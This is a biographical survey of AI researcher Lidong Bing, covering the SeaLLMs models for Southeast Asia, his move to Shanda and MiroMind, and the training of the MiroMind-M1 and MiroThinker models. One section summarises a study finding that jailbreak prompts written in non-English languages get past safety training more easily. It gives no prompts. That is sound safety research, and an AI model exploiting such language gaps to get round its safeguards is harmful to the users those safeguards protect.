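ChatGPT-3.5 stopped being a useful comparison long ago. SeaLLMs 3 added Tamil and Javanese and cost less to train. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), the SeaLLMs 3 method changes only the small part of the network that handles a particular language, one language at a time. Other groups have built models for Southeast Asia. *SEA-LION* (2025) describes a family of models from the national programme AI Singapore that covers eleven languages. An early SEA-LION model had scored no better than guessing in the lab's M3Exam tests. China Daily (2025) reported in November that a new version was built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

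Tests in *SEA-HELM* (2025) still showed much better results in English than in many Southeast Asian languages, although tuning small models for the region brought their results much closer to those of far larger ones.

### The launch and the ITU award

Alibaba announced SeaLLMs in December 2023 and let anyone use them for research or business. Alizila, the company's news site, covered the launch in *Alibaba’s DAMO Academy Unveils LLMs Designed For Southeast Asia*. In that report Bing, by then director of the Language Technology Lab, said the launch was meant to "hasten the democratization of AI" by "empowering communities historically underrepresented in the digital realm". Alizila also reported that SeaLLM could process text up to nine times longer than ChatGPT could in non-Latin languages. The token counts support this for Burmese, but the figure for Thai is about five. Luu Anh Tuan of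 Nanyang Technological University, a frequent co-author of Bing's, praised the models in the same report.

Alibaba also had commercial reasons to develop AI for Southeast Asia. Its shopping platform there, Lazada, was aiming for 300 million customers and $100 billion in turnover by 2030, according to Che in *Alibaba research unit unveils AI tailored for Southeast Asia*. An analyst told Yicai Global that Chinese sellers wanted AI tools to set up local services in the region quickly and cheaply.

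According to Shanda's profile of Bing, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, gave SeaLLMs an award. ITU's *AI for Good-Innovate for Impact* (2024) lists SeaLLMs among 53 projects chosen from 219 submissions, and ten of the 53 won prizes. Shanda doesn't name a prize, so "awarded" could mean that SeaLLMs won one of the ten or only that it was selected.

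The same profile says Bing "spearheaded" SeaLLMs and VideoLLaMA. The Singapore University of Technology and Design, where Wenxuan Zhang now teaches, calls Zhang "a driving force behind SeaLLMs" in *Assistant Professor Zhang Wenxuan featured in Forbes 30 Under 30 Asia* (2026). Both descriptions can be true, since Nguyen and Zhang were listed first among the 17 authors on the SeaLLMs paper, while Bing was the corresponding author and was listed last, as the head of a group usually is.

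### Safety in other languages

Safety training also depends on examples, and most of the public ones were in English. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, presented at ICLR in 2024, Yue Deng, Wenxuan Zhang and colleagues showed that safety training protected users less well in some languages than in English. For SeaLLMs, the lab collected examples by hand for each country on topics that were sensitive under local law or custom, which English safety data often omitted and sometimes contradicted. Following local law can also mean refusing to discuss subjects that a government dislikes, and Nguyen and colleagues did not say when their models should do so.

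Bing's quoted remarks at the launch are about who gets to use AI and don't mention safety. His views on safety from these years appear only in papers he co-wrote. In the study of search engines, he and his co-authors called for more transparency and factual accuracy, and in the personality study, for broader safety tests than checks on single sentences. Zhao and Li were the first authors, and the wording may be theirs.

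## The move to Shanda Group and its AI research

Bing most likely left Alibaba in the second half of 2024. He was the last author on the SeaLLMs 3 paper that July, and by January 2025 he was advertising jobs at Shanda on his homepage. Neither the homepage nor Shanda's profile of him gives a starting date. His publications don't show when he moved, because work with his old colleagues at DAMO kept coming out through 2025. dblp still lists DAMO as his current affiliation.

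Bing's homepage gives his title as "Vice President & Chief Scientist" of Shanda Group, with offices in Singapore and Shanghai. Shanda's profile of him gives it as chief AI scientist of the Shanda AI Research Institute (SARI), reporting to the group's chairman, Tianqiao Chen. He may well have held both posts. Shanda wrote that he "will establish and lead" SARI, so the profile probably dates from about the time he was hired.

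Chen founded Shanda as an online games company and later turned it into an investment group. He and his wife, Chrissy Luo, have committed more than $1 billion to brain research since 2016, according to *Entrepreneur Chen Tianqiao and Tsinghua AI Expert Launch Open-Source AGI Startup* (zhangxinyue, 2025). This interest carried over to SARI, whose stated aims are to make large models more usable and to combine AI with brain science.

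Few of Bing's later papers have much to do with the brain. The closest is probably a 2026 paper he co-wrote with Chuanrui Hu and others on EverMemOS, a memory system for language models. The system's design borrows from the engram, the trace that a memory leaves in the brain. It breaks conversations into small records of events and facts, groups related records into themes, and retrieves what it needs to answer a new question.

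### Papers and patents

Shanda credits Bing with "over 150 papers and 90 patents". The dblp database lists 337 entries for him: 170 conference papers, 14 journal articles and 153 preprints. Another database, csauthors, lists at least 210 papers from 2007 to 2024.

Much of the difference comes from preprints, since researchers in this field usually post a paper online before publishing it at a conference. For example, dblp lists the SeaExam paper once as a preprint and once as a conference paper. Without preprints, the dblp total falls to 184. That count was 167 at the end of 2024 and 149 a year earlier, so "over 150" is about right for published papers at the time Shanda was probably hiring him. The csauthors list also includes some works twice, such as M3Exam.

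The patent figure is harder to interpret because neither database covers patents. Shanda doesn't say whether it means granted patents or applications, and a company that files for one invention in three countries may count it three times.

### Bing's place at MiroMind

Bing's best-documented work since the move is for another of Chen's ventures, MiroMind, an AI research company that Shanda owns. In July 2025 he was the last and corresponding author of a paper on MiroMind-M1, the company's model for mathematical reasoning, and gave a MiroMind email address. MiroMind's relationship to SARI is unclear, as the company's announcements of January and March 2026 don't mention SARI. MiroMind may have grown out of SARI, or the same researchers may have worked for both.

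In August 2025 MiroMind launched an open research project under Jifeng Dai, a computer vision researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It included a research agent (a language model that can search the web and use other tools), the software to run it, and the data and code for training it. At the launch, Dai stressed that outsiders could reproduce everything. Chen had reportedly promised the team half the profits of the AI companies Shanda incubated. In a TMTPost report, zhangxinyue calls M1 central to the project but doesn't mention Bing.

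Dai left five months later. In *Strategic Realignment and Compliance Standards* (2026), a joint statement with Shanda dated 18 January, MiroMind described him as a technical advisor whose tenure was ending immediately. The launch report had given him a larger role, directing the team. The statement also split the business, with MiroMind doing only basic research, from Singapore, and separate Shanda subsidiaries building applications for local markets. Shanda attributed the change to differing national regulations without naming a country or a rule.

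On 12 March MiroMind (2026) announced three new lead scientists. Simon Shaolei Du of the University of Washington would run the training of reasoning models, Bo An of Nanyang Technological University would run agent systems, and Kaiyu Yang, formerly of Meta, would set up a laboratory for AI whose output a computer can verify. The announcement listed the company's headquarters as Redwood City, California, although the January statement had listed Singapore.

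Bing isn't named in the March announcement, but it covered only new arrivals. A technical paper from the same month, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), lists "L. Bing" among 15 core contributors. Its separate acknowledgment of people who had left the team includes Dai but not Bing, so he was very probably still working with MiroMind in March 2026. His formal title there, if any, is not known, nor is his post at the end of 2026.

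### Teaching a model mathematics

MiroMind-M1 is one of many attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek had released the model but not all its training details. In May 2025, Bing and colleagues published a survey of these attempts. Two months later, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) released their own models, data and training settings with the paper *MiroMind-M1*. Two of its seven joint first authors, Xingxuan Li and Yue Deng, had written papers with Bing while he was at Alibaba.

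They started from Qwen2.5, a family of Alibaba models, and trained in two stages. In the first, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate 719,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. These covered about 412,000 different problems, some with several solutions, although the abstract gives the number of problems as 719,000. The longest solutions were the most useful. In a test with 30,000 examples, choosing them instead of a random sample raised the score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition, from 29.6% to 35.2%.

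After this stage, the model scored 60.4% on AIME 2024 and 45.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 55.5% and 40.4% for a DeepSeek model built from the same base model. TMTPost reported that M1 had beaten DeepSeek-R1, but the DeepSeek model in this comparison was a small one trained on R1's solutions, not R1 itself.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and a program rewards correct answers. The team began with about a million problems and kept 62,000. It dropped proofs, which a simple program can't mark, and problems with answers longer than 20 characters, because a correct answer worded slightly differently might be marked wrong. It also dropped problems that another model had solved every time or never.

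The last rule follows from how the training works. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all the attempts are right, or all wrong, nothing stands out and the model learns nothing. The team also subtracted a penalty for repetition, equal to the share of the answer that was stuck in a loop:

advantage = (reward − penalty − group average) / group spread

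Suppose the model makes four attempts. One is right and scores 1, two are wrong and score 0, and the fourth is wrong and repeats itself for 40% of its length, so it scores −0.4. The average is 0.15. The right answer is 0.85 above it, the two ordinary wrong answers are 0.15 below, and the repetitive one is 0.55 below. The program divides these differences by the spread of the scores, then makes answers like the right one more likely and discourages the repetitive one most.

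Training also began with a low limit on answer length, which the team raised in stages. Answers over the limit received no reward, which encouraged the model to write shorter ones. Li and colleagues found that their 32-billion-parameter model wrote much shorter answers than Skywork-OR1, a comparable open model, with little loss of accuracy.

### An agent that searches the web

The company's research agent, MiroThinker, repeatedly writes down what it needs to find out, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. For example, if someone asked who designed the museum that opened in a European capital in the same year as a certain bridge, the agent might first look up the year the bridge opened. It would then search for museums that opened that year, read pages about the likely ones, and finally look up the architect. MiroThinker can also run code and download files.

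The version MiroMind described in *MiroThinker* (November 2025) could make up to 600 tool calls on one task, while earlier open models had managed fewer than 100. The model can handle about 256,000 tokens at once, which is roughly 430 tokens per call over 600 calls, less than a typical web page. To stay within that limit, the software keeps all of the agent's thoughts and actions but only the five most recent tool results. A smaller language model also reads each web page first and passes on only the relevant parts.

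MiroMind generated much of the training data automatically. A program followed links between documents, collected facts that connected them, and made those facts vaguer, for example by changing "Paris" to "a European capital". A language model then wrote questions that nobody could answer from a single page. MiroMind trained MiroThinker first on other models' successful searches, then on comparisons of right and wrong attempts, and finally with reinforcement learning.

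These are the percentages of questions the agents answered correctly. BrowseComp consists of questions about facts that are hard to find online, BrowseComp-ZH is its Chinese-language equivalent, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions.

| Test | MiroThinker v1.0, 72B | GPT-5 | MiroThinker-1.7 | MiroThinker-H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 47.1 | 54.9 | 74.0 | 88.2 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 55.6 | 65.0 | 75.3 | 84.4 |
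| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.7 | 35.2 | 42.9 | 47.7 |

The November model scored lower than GPT-5 on both browsing tests and slightly higher on the exam. It also scored 81.9% on 103 text-only questions from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, compared with 76.4% for GPT-5. MiroMind took most of its rivals' scores from other developers' reports, so the test conditions may have differed.

MiroMind argued that agents improve with more tool interaction, much as they do with larger models. Reinforcement learning made the 30-billion-parameter version call tools far more often, and its accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points on average. But the training could also have improved its choice of searches, so the result doesn't show that the extra calls caused the gain. The developers also found that some calls added little or nothing.

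### Adding checks

By March 2026 the company had changed its emphasis, arguing that a longer search can simply accumulate mistakes. It trained MiroThinker-1.7 to make each step more useful. On five tests, the small version of 1.7 scored about 17% better than a version 1.5 model of the same size, with 43% fewer rounds of interaction.

MiroThinker-H1 adds two kinds of checking to the 1.7 model. A local check during the search prompts the agent to consider alternatives and gather more evidence instead of following its first guess. A global check looks at the whole chain of evidence, sends the agent back if something is missing, and picks the best-supported answer. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In the earlier example, the agent would only need to verify a suggested museum's city and opening year.

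On 295 BrowseComp questions that MiroThinker-1.7 often got wrong, adding the local check alone raised the score from 32.1% to 58.5% and cut the average number of steps from 1,185 to 211. The higher score probably overstates the benefit, because almost any different system would do better on questions chosen for one system's failures. But this selection effect can't easily explain the large drop in steps.

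H1 scored 88.2% on BrowseComp, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.9% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 84.0%, but it needed four times its usual computing budget to reach that score. On the usual budget it scored 85.9%, level with Gemini. H1 scored lower than both models on Humanity's Last Exam. MiroMind released MiroThinker-1.7 and its smaller version as open-source models, but H1 was not part of that release.

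The company also had the agents write 50 long research reports. H1 came second overall with 78.0 points, behind ChatGPT's research agent with 81.0. The gap was widest on factual accuracy, where H1 scored 79.1 and ChatGPT's agent scored 85.5. The test used DeepResearchEval, a framework Bing had helped develop, so it wasn't fully independent of the company's researchers.

### Which prompts to train on

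Bing also continued to work on preference training, the last stage in building SeaLLMs, mostly with Yao Xiao, one of the first authors of the M1 paper. SeaLLMs had judged its own answers, but here a second model, the reward model, scores several answers to each prompt. The program picks a better and a worse one, and training lowers this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

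Here y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and π₀ is that probability before training. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. At the start, π and π₀ are equal and the loss is 0.69. With β at 1, making the better answer twice as likely and the worse one half as likely reduces the loss to 0.22.

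In a 2025 paper, Xiao, Bing and others found that it was better to pair the highest-scoring answer with one about two standard deviations below the average than with the lowest-scoring one. Pairing the highest with the lowest worked less well as the number of answers grew. If the scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the rejected answer should score about 3, even if another scores 1.

Their next paper, *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025), is about which prompts are worth using. They wrote it with Jung-jae Kim and Roy Ka-Wei Lee, and it was published in the Findings of ACL 2026. The researchers measured a prompt's difficulty by the average score of the model's own answers. A prompt whose four answers score 8, 7, 9 and 8 has an average of 8 and counts as easy, while one with an average of 2 counts as hard.

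Models trained on hard prompts did much worse than models trained on easy ones, and adding hard prompts to the easy ones slightly lowered performance. Training on only the easiest 30% gave better overall results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two tests of how well models respond to users' requests. Presenting the prompts in order of difficulty didn't help, nor did building better pairs of answers. The gap between easy and hard prompts narrowed in more capable models, so prompts that are useless to a small model may still help a larger one.

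Measured difficulty depends on the reward model, which may give low scores to good answers on some subjects or in some styles. Some of the "hard" prompts may therefore be ones that the model can answer well but the reward model scores too low. Unreliable scoring would still be a reason to leave them out.

Another paper by Xiao, Bing and others, listed in the ACL Anthology for a 2026 conference, describes a training method that doesn't use a reward model. A program removes paragraphs from a long document, and the model has to choose the missing ones from a set of candidates and put them in the right places. The original document provides the answers, so nobody has to label the data. The training raised scores on RULER, a test of how well models handle long texts, by nearly 10 points.
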